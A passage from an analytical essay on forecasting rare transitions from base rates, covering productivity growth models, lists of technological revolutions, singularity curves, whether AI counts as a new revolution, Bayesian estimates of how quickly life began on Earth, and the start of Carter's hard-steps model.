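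They fitted both models to US data from 1890 to 2022 and compared forecasts made ten years ahead. They started with a 90% prior in favour of exponential growth, but by the end of the period the evidence had moved almost all the weight to the additive model. The additive model also forecast better in most of the 23 countries they examined. Under the additive model, the slowdown in productivity growth that has puzzled economists since the 1970s needs no special explanation, because a constant addition is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

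Jones and colleagues fitted both models to the same American figures, allowing each two changes of trend. The additive model showed a clear increase in the 1930s and little sign of a second change. The exponential model showed a step up around the 1940s and a step down around the 1960s. A forecaster would therefore count one event under the additive model and two under the exponential one.

They suggest that, over a longer period, productivity in the leading economies grew along three straight lines, from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and from 1930 until today. Counting each new line as an event gives the highest forecasts in the table below, which also includes Yakovenko's date for population. All windows are anchored, and all probabilities are for the next hundred years.

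| Events counted | Window opens | Chance of another |
|---|---|---|
| English productivity starts to grow | 1600 | 19% |
| World population growth becomes hyperbolic | 1700 | 23% |
| English productivity speeds up | 1810 | 32% |
| Both English breaks | 1600 | 34% |
| Three straight lines of productivity | 1650 | 51% |
| Only the latest of those lines | 1930 | 51% |

The rows cover events of very different sizes. In the US estimates, the amount added to productivity each year rose about three and a half times between the 1920s and 1950. Hanson's transitions made the whole economy grow at least 144 times as fast. So there could be a 51% chance of another change like the one in 1930 and only a very small chance of another Industrial Revolution in Hanson's sense.

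Additive growth also affects forecasts that measure waiting time in doublings. If productivity took 40 years to double after 1947, the next doubling takes 80. Total output can grow faster than productivity because capital accumulates too, but five doublings in the next century would be harder to reach. With only three doublings, the chance of a new mode under Erdil's formula falls from 29% to 19%.

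Knowing more about how growth behaves between breaks doesn't help much in predicting when the next break will come. Neither model could predict the change of the 1930s, and both models' forecasts from earlier data were too low for the 1950s.

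## Lists of technological revolutions and historical milestones

A forecaster can count the inventions behind breaks in growth figures instead of the breaks themselves. Authors disagree even more about these counts, listing two, three, five or two dozen technological revolutions. Others have listed milestones going back to the Big Bang and fitted curves that reach infinity on a particular date.

### General-purpose technologies

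The longest economic lists count general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies* and argued that a few key technologies appear to drive whole eras of growth. They classed a technology as general-purpose if it spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and makes it easier to invent new products and processes.

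Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, used these three tests to compare electricity and information technology in the United States. They called these two perhaps the most important general-purpose technologies to date, though they noted that economists often include steam and internal combustion. They start each era when the technology reached a 1% share in the median industry. This was 1894 for electricity, measured by its share of horsepower in manufacturing, and 1971 for information technology, measured by its share of capital. They did not use earlier events, such as the opening of Thomas Edison's first large power station in 1882 or a mainframe computer's prediction of the winner of the 1952 presidential election, because neither technology was yet in wide use.

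With two events and an anchored window starting in 1894, the time-invariant rule with a virtual success gives a 34% chance of another within 30 years. Starting the window in 1882 lowers the chance to 32%. The date of the second event doesn't matter, since the formula uses only the number of events and the length of the window. But the 1% test changes what the forecast means, because a technology invented in 2050 that few firms have adopted by 2056 would not count.

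*Economic Transformations* (Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, 2005) lists 24 technologies from the last 10,000 years, starting with the domestication of plants. Eight of them, including writing, bronze and the water wheel, date from before the fifteenth century. The three-masted sailing ship and printing came next, and the other 14 have appeared since the late eighteenth century. These 14 include lean production (the Japanese method of manufacturing with very little stock) and nanotechnology, which was still unproven in 2005.

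The same three economists later set out six criteria. According to Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, a general-purpose technology

- develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies,
- makes many other inventions possible,
- helps to transform the economy and often society and politics,
- has no close substitutes,
- has a wide range of applications, and
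- starts out crude and becomes more complex.

They left out any effect on productivity, because they wanted to be able to ask whether such technologies raise it.

Two examples from Bekar and colleagues show that these criteria only loosely determine the count. Lasers meet all six but are missing from the list of 24. The count also depends on whether a technology must have "many uses" or only be "widely used". Ships have one use, moving things, but people move things by ship for almost every purpose. Bekar and colleagues prefer the "widely used" definition. Requiring "many uses" would exclude printing, sailing ships, railways, cars, aeroplanes and presumably iron steamships, leaving 18 of the 24. For a window starting in 1775, the stricter definition lowers the estimated chance of another general-purpose technology within 30 years from 79% to 68%.

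### Doubts about the category

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. He asked whether the histories of steam, electricity and information technology have enough in common to be grouped together. A technology with one purpose can have a large effect on productivity, as the cotton gin arguably did, and one with many purposes, such as the felt-tipped pen, can have hardly any. He also complained that economists wrongly treated the dynamo as the breakthrough in electric power, since engineers had been developing it for decades and it was the steam turbine that made commercial power possible.

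Bekar and colleagues reply that the felt-tipped pen fails their test because it has many close substitutes, and that their theory allows other inventions to matter just as much. They partly concede the point about the dynamo, and now argue that electricity was a body of knowledge that grew over centuries, with no single critical invention. They compare their category to "monopoly" or "capital-intensive industry", which economists find useful even though firms vary continuously.

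This defence is reasonable for someone building a theory of growth, but a forecaster has to count the entries, and a continuum has no definite number of them. Bekar and colleagues accept that some technologies will always fall just short of qualifying. They also accept that the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, with no definite date in between. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet the three older tests to some degree. In a review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asked why the wheel and the engine are on the list but the pulley, the lever and the ball-bearing are not. He also wondered whether "factory production" is a technique at all. Petralia (2018) found no clear consensus on how to identify these technologies, although economists had been writing about them for more than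 20 years.

The arrival of such a technology also may not be a regime change. Mokyr reports that Lipsey and colleagues considered steam a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power. In the American data, productivity grew more slowly early in the electrical and computer eras than in the decades before. A high chance of another general-purpose technology therefore doesn't imply a high chance of faster growth.

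### Three revolutions or five

Other authors count periods in which many inventions arrived together. Gordon (2012), in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, lists three industrial revolutions. The first (1750 to 1830) brought steam and railways. The second (1870 to 1900) brought many inventions, including electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. The third, from 1960, brought computers and mobile phones. Gordon credits the second with some 80 years of fairly rapid productivity growth and the third with a revival that lasted only from 1996 to 2004. A forecaster counting only revolutions as large as the second would count one instead of three.

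The economist Carlota Perez lists five technological revolutions, beginning in 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971. She defines a revolution as a cluster of closely related innovations that transforms the whole economy. It usually includes a cheap input that every industry uses, such as oil or microchips, and a new infrastructure for transport or communication. A single technology does not count as a revolution. Electricity, one of Jovanovic and Rousseau's two events, is only part of her third revolution, because generators and long-distance cables depended on cheap steel.

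*Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) compares several rival lists. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee divide the period since the late 1700s into two machine ages, the second beginning around 2000. Klaus Schwab counts four industrial revolutions, with the fourth under way. Perez and Murray Leach don't think evidence can show which list is correct, because each author divides history to answer a different question.

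The table applies the same rule to each list. Every window starts at a listed event. Where an author gives only "the late eighteenth century" as a date, the window starts in 1775.

| List | Events | Window opens | Chance of another within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsey and colleagues, whole list | 24 | 8000 BC | 7% |
| The same, from the three-masted ship | 16 | 1450 | 56% |
| The same, from steam and the factory | 14 | 1775 | 79% |
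| Perez and Murray Leach | 5 | 1771 | 43% |
| Schwab | 4 | 1784 | 37% |
| Jovanovic and Rousseau | 2 | 1894 | 34% |
| Steam, electricity and information technology | 3 | 1775 | 29% |
| Gordon | 3 | 1750 | 27% |
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee | 2 | 1775 | 20% |
| Gordon, second revolution only | 1 | 1870 | 16% |

The highest and lowest figures come from the same list. The 7% is hard to defend because a constant rate would put 0.6 entries in the last 250 years, but 14 of the 24 fall in that period. From 1775 the rate looks steady, with six entries before 1900 and eight after. The 79% is therefore a fair forecast of the arrival of something at least as important as lean production.

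The lists that start in the eighteenth century and have two to five entries give between 20% and 43%. This range is narrow considering how much their authors disagree, but some of them would reject the model behind it. Gordon thinks that the growth of the past 250 years may be a unique episode, since many of the gains from the second revolution, such as the move from farms to cities, could happen only once. On that view, the rate of such events should fall as people use up the possibilities.

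Perez's list departs from the model in the opposite direction, because its events are too evenly spaced. The gaps between them are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. If three dates fell at random between 1771 and 1971, the chance of every gap being at least 33 years would be about 4%. The definition may partly explain this, since a revolution has to work its way through the whole economy, and two of them can hardly start ten years apart. But if the regularity is real, a forecaster should take account of the 55 years since 1971, which already exceed two of the four gaps. The chance of a sixth revolution by 2056 would then be much higher than 43%. In 1940 Simon Kuznets objected that Joseph Schumpeter had not proved that innovations arrive in fifty-year waves. Perez has since dropped Schumpeter's claim that the waves appear in total output, which leaves fewer ways to test them.

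### Milestones since the Big Bang

In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis collected more than a dozen lists of the most important events in the history of the universe, from sources such as encyclopaedias and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". He grouped events that lay close together and arrived at 28 "canonical milestones". The first is the Big Bang, and the last combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

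To turn this list into a forecast, Modis assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The amount of change is then inversely proportional to the gap between milestones. Both an exponential curve and a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape and levels off, fitted the record, because the first half of a logistic curve looks almost exponential. On the exponential curve, milestones would arrive every few years and then even more often, while on the logistic curve, change was already near its peak and the gaps would soon lengthen.

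Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used Modis's data in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted 15 lists on one chart, with the age of each event on one axis and the time to the next event on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fell close to a straight line, which he took as evidence that evolution and technology have been accelerating for billions of years. He based his date for the singularity, 2045, mainly on trends in computing power and used the chart as support.

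The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate list of about 20 turning points since the origin of life. He found that each interval was shorter than the one before by a factor of about 2.67. Intervals that shrink at this rate add up to a finite total, so if the pattern continued, infinitely many turning points would occur by a finite date, called the singularity. Andrey Korotayev later fitted a hyperbola to both lists, with the number of milestones per year proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date of the singularity. The curve explained over 99% of the variation in each list. Korotayev interpreted t* as roughly the time when acceleration gives way to a slowdown, and did not expect change to become infinitely fast.

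| Forecast | What it implied | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Modis (2002), exponential curve | About five new milestones by 2021 | Modis found none |
| Modis (2002), logistic curve | Next milestone in the 2030s | Not yet due |
| Panov (2005) | Singularity in 2004, give or take 15 years | The range ended in 2019 |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |
| Korotayev (2018), Panov's list | Singularity in 2027 | Due next year |
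| Korotayev (2018), Modis's and Kurzweil's data | Singularity in 2029 | Not yet due |

In 2021, Modis made the assessment in the first row, having seen nothing from the previous twenty years that compared with the internet, the transistor, nuclear energy or the structure of DNA. Somebody else might have counted the smartphone or gene editing, but reaching five would have required a much looser test than the one that yielded only 28 events in nearly 14 billion years. Panov's forecast is harder to judge. No infinite burst of change had occurred by 2019, but such a burst was impossible anyway, and a gradual end to the acceleration would take decades to recognise.

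### A straight line without acceleration

Recent events may crowd these lists only because people remember them better, an objection Modis raised himself. In 2006, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a pattern in which the intervals between great events kept halving over 40,000 years and converged on about 2040. He then asked whether the pattern was just a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

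A small example shows that memory alone would be enough. Suppose that exactly one notable event has happened every year for ten billion years, so that nothing has ever accelerated. A historian draws up a list and gives equal space to each tenfold step in age:

| Years before the list | Notable events | Entries on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 1 |
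| … | … | … |
| 1 billion to 10 billion | 9 billion | 1 |

If the historian picks the oldest event in each row, the ten entries are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to 10 billion years old. The next entry after one of age a has age a/10, so the gap between them is 0.9a. Taking logarithms,

log(gap) = log(a) + log(0.9)

This gives a straight line with a slope of one, as in Kurzweil's chart. With k entries per tenfold step, the gap becomes a(1 − 10^(−1/k)), which changes the height of the line but not its slope. Panov's factor of 2.67 corresponds to about 2.3 entries per step. Korotayev's hyperbola also follows, because a density of entries proportional to 1/a puts the same number in every tenfold step.

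The example also produces a singularity, because the gaps shrink to nothing at age zero, the day the historian made the list. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2006 that a chart drawn like Kurzweil's would show the singularity arriving "now" in whatever year somebody drew it. Panov's central estimate for the singularity, 2004, fell within a year or so of its publication.

The close fit adds little support for Korotayev's later singularity dates, because they depend almost entirely on the last few entries, where the bias towards recent events is strongest. Moving the singularity date t* from 2000 to 2027 lengthens the distance to an event in 8000 BC by 0.3%, which is too little to see on a logarithmic chart, but it lengthens the distance to an event in 1950 from 50 years to 77.

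A list like this is no use for a constant-rate forecast either, because the result depends heavily on where the window starts. In the example, an anchored window starting at the 100-year-old entry contains two events and gives a 41% chance of another entry within 30 years. The chance falls to 8.5% if the window starts at the 1,000-year-old entry and to 1.2% if it starts at the 10,000-year-old entry, because each tenfold step back adds only one event.

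Kurzweil answered the charge of bias by saying that 15 lists by different people with different purposes all show the same trend. This agreement rules out one author's eccentric choices as the explanation, but not a bias that all the authors share. Korotayev stresses that two independently compiled lists gave dates only two years apart. The dates would also agree if both authors gave equal space to each tenfold step and ended their lists at about the same time.

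The defenders' better reply is that the example proves only that the chart could look this way without acceleration. Few people would claim that as much happened in an average century of the Precambrian, when most life was microscopic, as in the twentieth century. World output and population, which can be estimated without choosing milestones, also grew much faster after 1700 than before. Acceleration probably occurred, but these charts add little evidence for it and almost none for a date.

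Older lists might help to show whether milestones really came faster over time or whether people just remember recent ones better. If milestones really were converging on about 2030 at Panov's pace, the last two entries on a list drawn up in 1900 should be more than two centuries apart. If memory produces the pattern, those entries should fall close together just before 1900.

### Whether AI is another entry

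Whether AI belongs on these lists began to matter in practice when people started arguing about how fast it would change the economy. Perez (2024) argues in *What Is AI's Place in History?* that AI does not start a new revolution. Because it depends on microprocessors and the internet, she places it in the information revolution that began in 1971, much as plastics belonged to the age of oil and mass production. Perez accepts that AI will transform or eliminate many industries, and thinks it could prepare a sixth revolution together with biotechnology and new materials. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) relayed this argument in December 2025. That same month, Kishtainy (2025) suggested in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that AI may be a separate general-purpose technology comparable to steam and electricity, whose full effect will take time.

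The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for treating AI like earlier technologies in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They argue that AI will spread slowly because inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to change how they work are separate steps. The last step has taken decades for every earlier general-purpose technology. Factories had to redesign their floors before they gained much from electric motors, and by Jovanovic and Rousseau's measure American electrification took 35 years, from 1894 to 1929.

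In the same month, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon exceeds human abilities. They expected AI's effects over the following decade to exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. If AI can do the work of adapting organisations, the slow step in Narayanan and Kapoor's account also speeds up. People from both sides wrote a joint article later in 2025. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do essentially everything people can, and that AI with that ability would not be normal if it came soon. They disagreed mainly about how soon to expect it.

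The mathematical proofs of 2026 are evidence for the view that AI's abilities would grow quickly. They are weaker evidence about the economy, because a computer can check a proof without any firm reorganising.

Each classification leads to a different count and also changes what the forecast is about:

| How AI is classified | Past events counted | What is forecast | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
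| Part of the information revolution | 5 since 1771 | A sixth revolution | 43% |
| A general-purpose technology that has already arrived | 4 since 1775, including AI | The next one after AI | 36% |
| A possible change as large as industry | 1 in 250 years | That change | 11% |
| The same, counted from farming | 2 in 10,000 years | That change | 0.6% |
| Unlike anything since humans appeared | 0 in 200,000 years | That change | 0.015% |

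The third and fourth rows use the two most recent of Hanson's growth modes. The second row already counts AI, which raises the forecast for whatever comes next from 29% to 36%, so the 36% is not a forecast of AI itself. In the last three rows AI is the event being forecast, and the more unusual a forecaster takes it to be, the lower the probability.

The estimate falls because of the choice of reference class, not because of any evidence about AI. Calling something unprecedented removes the past cases from the count and lengthens the window in which nothing like it happened. The last row is therefore a weak reason to dismiss *AI 2027*. The same calculation in 1940 would have given nuclear weapons almost no chance, even though physicists had already split the uranium nucleus.

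## The origin of life: estimating a rate from one early event

There are too many candidate technological revolutions to choose from, but only one known origin of life, since all known organisms descend from a common ancestor. Life appeared early, within a billion years of when Earth had oceans (by about 4.4 billion years ago), and perhaps within 200 million. This is only weak evidence that life starts easily on planets like the early Earth, although many people infer that it does, because observers can exist only on planets where life started early enough to produce them.

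### A rate and three dates

The standard model comes from Spiegel and Turner's *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011). It treats the start of life as a Poisson process with a rate of λ per billion years, running from when a planet becomes habitable until conditions no longer allow life to begin. Chemists don't know how life started, so the model combines every possible route into this one rate.

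The calculation uses three dates: when the planet became habitable, when it left the earliest surviving evidence of life, and the latest that life could have started and still produced observers by now. Δt₁ is the time from habitability to the earliest evidence, and Δt₂ is the time from habitability to the latest possible start. In the case Spiegel and Turner call optimistic, Earth became habitable 0.5 billion years after it formed, the earliest evidence of life dates from 0.7 billion years, and evolution needs at least a billion years to produce observers. Earth is now 4.5 billion years old, so life had to start by 3.5 billion years. Δt₁ is therefore 0.2 billion years and Δt₂ is 3 billion years.

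Life starts within a time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). Observers can only find themselves on planets where it started within Δt₂, so the probability that they see a start as early as Earth's is

P = (1 − e^(−λΔt₁)) ÷ (1 − e^(−λΔt₂))

The denominator corrects for selection, just as leaving the first event out of an anchored window does, though here the date of the event can still carry some information.

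### A million planets

Suppose there are a million planets like the early Earth. At a fast rate, life would start on each planet once per 100 million years on average (λ = 10), and at a slow rate, once per 100 billion years (λ = 0.01).

| | Fast rate | Slow rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets where life starts within 0.2 billion years | 865,000 | 2,000 | 433 |
| Planets where life starts within 3 billion years | 1,000,000 | 29,600 | 34 |
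| Early starts as a share of planets that could have observers | 86% | 6.8% | 13 |

Life's early start on Earth favours the fast rate by 433 to 1 without the correction and by 13 to 1 with it. This ratio is called the Bayes factor, and a person multiplies their prior odds by it to get their odds after seeing the evidence.

The difference grows if the slow rate is even lower. At one start per ten trillion years, the uncorrected factor is about 43,000 and the corrected one is still 13. When life is very rare, but does start on a planet within the 3 billion years, it is equally likely to start at any point in that period. One such planet in 15 therefore has an early start, however low the rate, and the factor can never exceed Δt₂/Δt₁, which is 15 here. Spiegel and Turner also consider a conservative case, in which the first evidence of life dates from 1.3 billion years after Earth formed and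 life had to start by 1.4 billion years. The factor is then 1.1, which is almost no evidence. To get a factor of 300, they had to assume that life appeared within ten million years of the first chance, and they know of no direct evidence that it did.

They also assume that a planet is equally likely to produce observers whenever life starts, provided it starts in time. If an early start improves the chances, observers will see early starts more often, which weakens the evidence further.

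### Does our existence count as evidence?

The correction goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, who argued in 1983 that we would find life on our own planet whether life starts easily or hardly ever. Whitmire (2025) rejects this, arguing that Earth before life was a fair sample of lifeless planets, so what happened next is evidence about all of them. Whitmire calculates a Bayes factor above 10 for a fast start, which turns even prior odds into a probability above 0.91. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) sets out both positions and notes that a single data point has limited significance even if Whitmire is right. The weakness in Whitmire's argument is that we consider Earth because we live on it, rather than because someone picked it while it was lifeless and then waited.

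Another way to resist the correction is to accept the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for theories under which more observers exist. In the example above, the fast rate gives 33.8 times as many planets that could have observers. Multiplying the corrected factor of 12.8 by 33.8 restores the original 433, so anyone who accepts the assumption can ignore the selection effect.

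This rule has a serious drawback, which *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) shows for a closely related rule. Under that related rule, a prisoner who had never left a cell, and who started with no idea how common life is, even to an order of magnitude, could be 99.9% sure that life starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues prefer to use the probability that a given person exists and is also the one picked from all observers. Their formula keeps the correction and adds a factor of 1 − e^(−NλT), where N is the number of habitable planets and T is how long each stays habitable. That factor counts only against rates so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. They conclude that the early start of life does not rule out pessimistic views of how common it is.

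### Three priors

The corrected evidence is so weak that the answer depends mostly on the prior. Spiegel and Turner tried three priors: one flat in λ, one flat in its logarithm, and one flat in the average waiting time 1/λ. The first two are the gamma priors with a = 1 and a = 0, cut off at both ends. They capped the rate at 1,000 per billion years and tried lower limits of 0.001, 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻²², which correspond roughly to life starting once per 200 stars, once per galaxy and once in the observable universe.

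The table applies their formula to the optimistic case and gives the probability that life starts less than once per billion years.

| Prior | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in λ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Flat in log λ, down to 0.001 | 50% | 9% |
| Flat in log λ, down to 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% |
| Flat in log λ, down to 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% |
| Flat in 1/λ, up to 1,000 billion years | 99.9% | 99.4% |

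Spiegel and Turner give 12% for the second row, though integrating their formula gives 9%. People in the top and bottom rows start out nearly certain of opposite conclusions and remain so after considering the same evidence from Earth. Spiegel and Turner favour the logarithmic prior because it represents ignorance of the rate's scale, but it needs a lower limit on the rate, which Earth's history doesn't provide.

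This explains how Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis could conclude in 2002, at 95% confidence, that life starts on more than 13% of Earth-like planets at least a billion years old. Spiegel and Turner point out that the 2002 method amounts to a flat prior on the chance of life within a billion years, which for low rates is nearly the same as the prior in the top row. Brewer's *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) had already found that the conclusion came mainly from this prior, and that low rates remain plausible under a logarithmic one.

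### Kipping's odds

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping looks for a result that people with different priors could share. He adds a second Poisson process, the evolution of intelligent observers, which begins once life exists. Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long this takes, whereas Kipping treats its rate as unknown too. Both processes must finish within T = 5.304 billion years, the time from the first oceans to the end of plant life, which Kipping expects about 0.9 billion years from now as the Sun grows brighter.

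Kipping then compares two extremes, one where life starts very fast and one where it starts very slowly, with intelligence evolving slowly in both. Let t′ be the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life.

If life starts fast, only the wait for intelligence is in doubt. It could have ended at any point in T, and the chance that it matches Earth's record, which fixes it to within t′, is t′/T. If both processes are slow, every pair of waits that fits into T is equally likely. With one wait on each axis of a graph, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2, and the pairs that match Earth's record fill a square of area t′². The chance of a match is therefore 2t′²/T², and

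odds in favour of a fast start = (t′/T) ÷ (2t′²/T²) = T/(2t′)

The 2 comes from the selection effect. An early start leaves more time for intelligence to evolve, so planets with early starts are over-represented among those with observers. If t′ is large, part of the square lies outside the triangle and the formula changes. The odds rise if intelligence evolves faster, so Kipping treats this figure as a minimum.

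In 2020 Kipping calculated the odds using two dates for the earliest life. With microfossils 3.465 billion years old, t′ is 0.939 billion years and the odds are 2.8 to 1. With disputed traces of carbon 4.1 billion years old, t′ is 0.304 billion years and the odds are 8.7 to 1. Both are below 10 to 1, the level statisticians conventionally call strong evidence.

*Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) updates the odds to 13 to 1 in favour of rapid abiogenesis. The formula is unchanged, and the only new input is a date of 4.2 billion years ago for LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of all living cells, which cuts t′ to 0.204. Other changes matter much less. Assuming that plants survive another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9 raises the odds to 15 to 1, and the least favourable lifespan lowers them to 11.3 to 1. If an unknown civilisation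 existed 350 million years ago, meaning that intelligence evolved sooner, the odds would still be at least 10.4 to 1.

### What counts as the first trace

The odds depend on which trace of life a person accepts as the earliest, because t′ is in the denominator. The table uses Kipping's formula and his other inputs.

| Earliest trace accepted | Age, billions of years | Odds for a fast start |
|---|---|---|
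| Layered mounds and microfossils, Strelley Pool, Australia | 3.43 | 2.7 |
| Microfossils in Kipping's 2020 analysis, Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 |
| Layered mounds, Isua, Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Graphite, Labrador | 3.95 | 5.8 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal, Australia | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| LUCA, from a molecular clock | 4.2 | 13 |
| Filaments, Nuvvuagittuq, Quebec, at their greatest possible age | 4.3 | 26 |

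An earlier start for life would improve the odds that life arises easily, but the evidence for earlier dates is weaker. The Strelley Pool rocks hold some of the most widely accepted evidence, according to *Organo-mineral associations in chert of the 3.5 Ga Mount Ada Basalt*, which also describes a long dispute over slightly older Australian structures that hot fluids might have produced without life. *Evaluating Biogenicity on the Geological Record With Synchrotron-Based Techniques* reports a reinterpretation of the Greenland mounds, which may be layers that bent after burial. *Geochemistry and the Origin of Life* lists the Labrador graphite as the oldest evidence but calls the interpretation of such ancient records controversial.

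The case for life 4.1 billion years ago rests on graphite inside one crystal. Living things take up the lighter form of carbon more readily, and this graphite is rich in it. Westall (2025) argues in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* that processes in the crust, or material from meteorites, could produce the same ratio of light to heavy carbon. Westall also thinks the Quebec filaments are more likely to be 3.7 billion years old than 4.3 billion, which would cut the odds from 26:1 to 3.8:1. The filaments may not be fossils. *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* cites studies that attribute them to chemical precipitation or later heating of the rock.

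These disputes could bias the odds in either direction. Life must be older than its first fossil, so a secure date can only understate how early it began, which lowers the estimated odds. But the oldest of seven disputed claims is likely to be mistaken, and relying on it would then inflate the odds even if the other six were correct.

The date for LUCA comes from a molecular clock, so it doesn't depend on any one rock. A molecular clock uses the differences between lineages' genes to estimate when they split, with fossils and chemical traces to set the pace. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, used five pairs of duplicated genes that LUCA already carried. Its descendants inherited both copies, so the same split appears twice in each gene family's tree, and each fossil can calibrate the tree in two places. They estimate that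 LUCA lived between 4.09 and 4.33 billion years ago. They also infer that it had about 2,600 proteins, similar to a modern bacterium, so life must have begun some time before.

At the younger end of that range, the odds are 8.4. Moody and colleagues also combine their analyses into a wider range, from 3.94 to 4.52 billion years. At its younger end, the odds are 5.7. The formula has no meaning at its older end, which is earlier than the first oceans.

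The clock also needs a maximum age, and Moody and colleagues used the collision that formed the Moon, which they date to 4.51 billion years ago. *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* uses their results, which place the gene duplications before LUCA between 4.45 and 4.52 billion years ago. These dates are close to the limit, so the assumed maximum probably has a large influence on the answer. Westall cites a newer date for the collision, 4.36 billion years ago. If the oceans became habitable 4.34 billion years ago and LUCA's date stayed the same, the odds would rise to 19. But that date would probably change, because the clock's maximum age would have to be lowered too.

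Other researchers have not settled on 4.2 billion years. Teng and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring ancestral age and metabolic traits*, call the estimate the most precise so far but question whether the duplicated genes always passed from parent to offspring, as the method requires. A 2026 study, *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, allows a range of 4.4 to 3.5 billion years ago for the first split among LUCA's descendants.

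### What odds of 13 to 1 support

The conclusion from Kipping's Bayes factor still depends on the prior. It raises the probability that life starts quickly from 50% to 93% for someone who began with even odds between a fast and a slow start, but only from 1% to 12% for someone who began more doubtful, perhaps because the chemistry looks difficult.

Kipping proposes the Jeffreys prior for the fraction of replays of Earth's history in which life would start. This prior treats success and failure symmetrically, but it gives only a 2% chance that life would start in fewer than one replay in a thousand. The logarithmic prior that extends down to one origin in the observable universe gives the same outcome a 73% chance. Either prior could be called neutral, but they disagree most about the very low rates that the evidence can't distinguish.

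The minimum of 13 also assumes a single slow step between the first life and intelligent observers. With two slow steps, the same reasoning gives a minimum of T/(3t′), or 8.7, because an early start is even more necessary when more slow steps must follow it.

Kipping also cautions that the date for LUCA may be wrong and that conditions like the early Earth's may be very rare. The odds describe what would happen if Earth's history were repeated, so they can favour a fast start here even if there is hardly any life elsewhere. Spiegel and Turner add that if the rate varies between planets, observers are more likely to live where it is high, which makes Earth's rate a poor guide to the average.

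A second, independent origin of life would be far better evidence than any improvement in the date of the first, because our existence guarantees that we find life on Earth but not that we find it on Mars. Spiegel and Turner consider the case in which life also arose on Mars, within half a billion years of the planet becoming habitable and at the same underlying rate, λ per billion years. The probability of that extra event is 1 − e^(−λ/2), which approaches zero as λ does, so finding that it happened would make very low rates improbable. Under the logarithmic prior that extends down to 10⁻²², the chance that life starts less than once per billion years would fall from 38% to 1%, and lowering the limit further would make almost no difference.

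## How many improbable steps led to intelligent life

Before anyone could ask how likely the start of life was, life had to start, some cells had to acquire nuclei, some of those had to form animals, and one kind of animal had to begin to talk. Brandon Carter, who had warned against reading too much into life's presence on Earth, also proposed a way to estimate how many of these changes were improbable. Most forecasts use a count of events to estimate a rate, but Carter's method estimates the count from the length of the window for life on Earth and how late in it humans appeared.

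### A suspicious coincidence

In 1983 Carter noted that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. The Sun's life depends on how fast it burns hydrogen, which has no obvious connection with how fast animals evolve, so the two times could easily have differed by a factor of a thousand. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to live on a much younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter thought it more likely that intelligent life usually takes far longer. Most planets would then never produce it, and on the few that did, it would have to evolve before the star failed, so the inhabitants would find that the two times were similar.

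Carter attributed the long wait to a few hard steps. A hard step is a change that intelligent life requires but that takes longer, on average, than the time available for it. The model leaves out easy steps because they take little time. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

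### Why hard steps spread out evenly

Suppose n hard steps must happen in order within a window of length T. Once the previous step has happened, step i occurs at a constant rate λᵢ, so the probability density of waiting a time s for it is λᵢ e^(−λᵢs). The average wait, 1/λᵢ, is much longer than T, so the exponential stays close to 1 throughout the window and the density is almost flat. Multiplying the densities for all n steps gives about λ₁λ₂…λₙ whatever the dates of the steps, so every set of dates in the right order is about equally likely.

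Adding up all the sets of dates that end before time t gives

P(all n steps by t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ/n!

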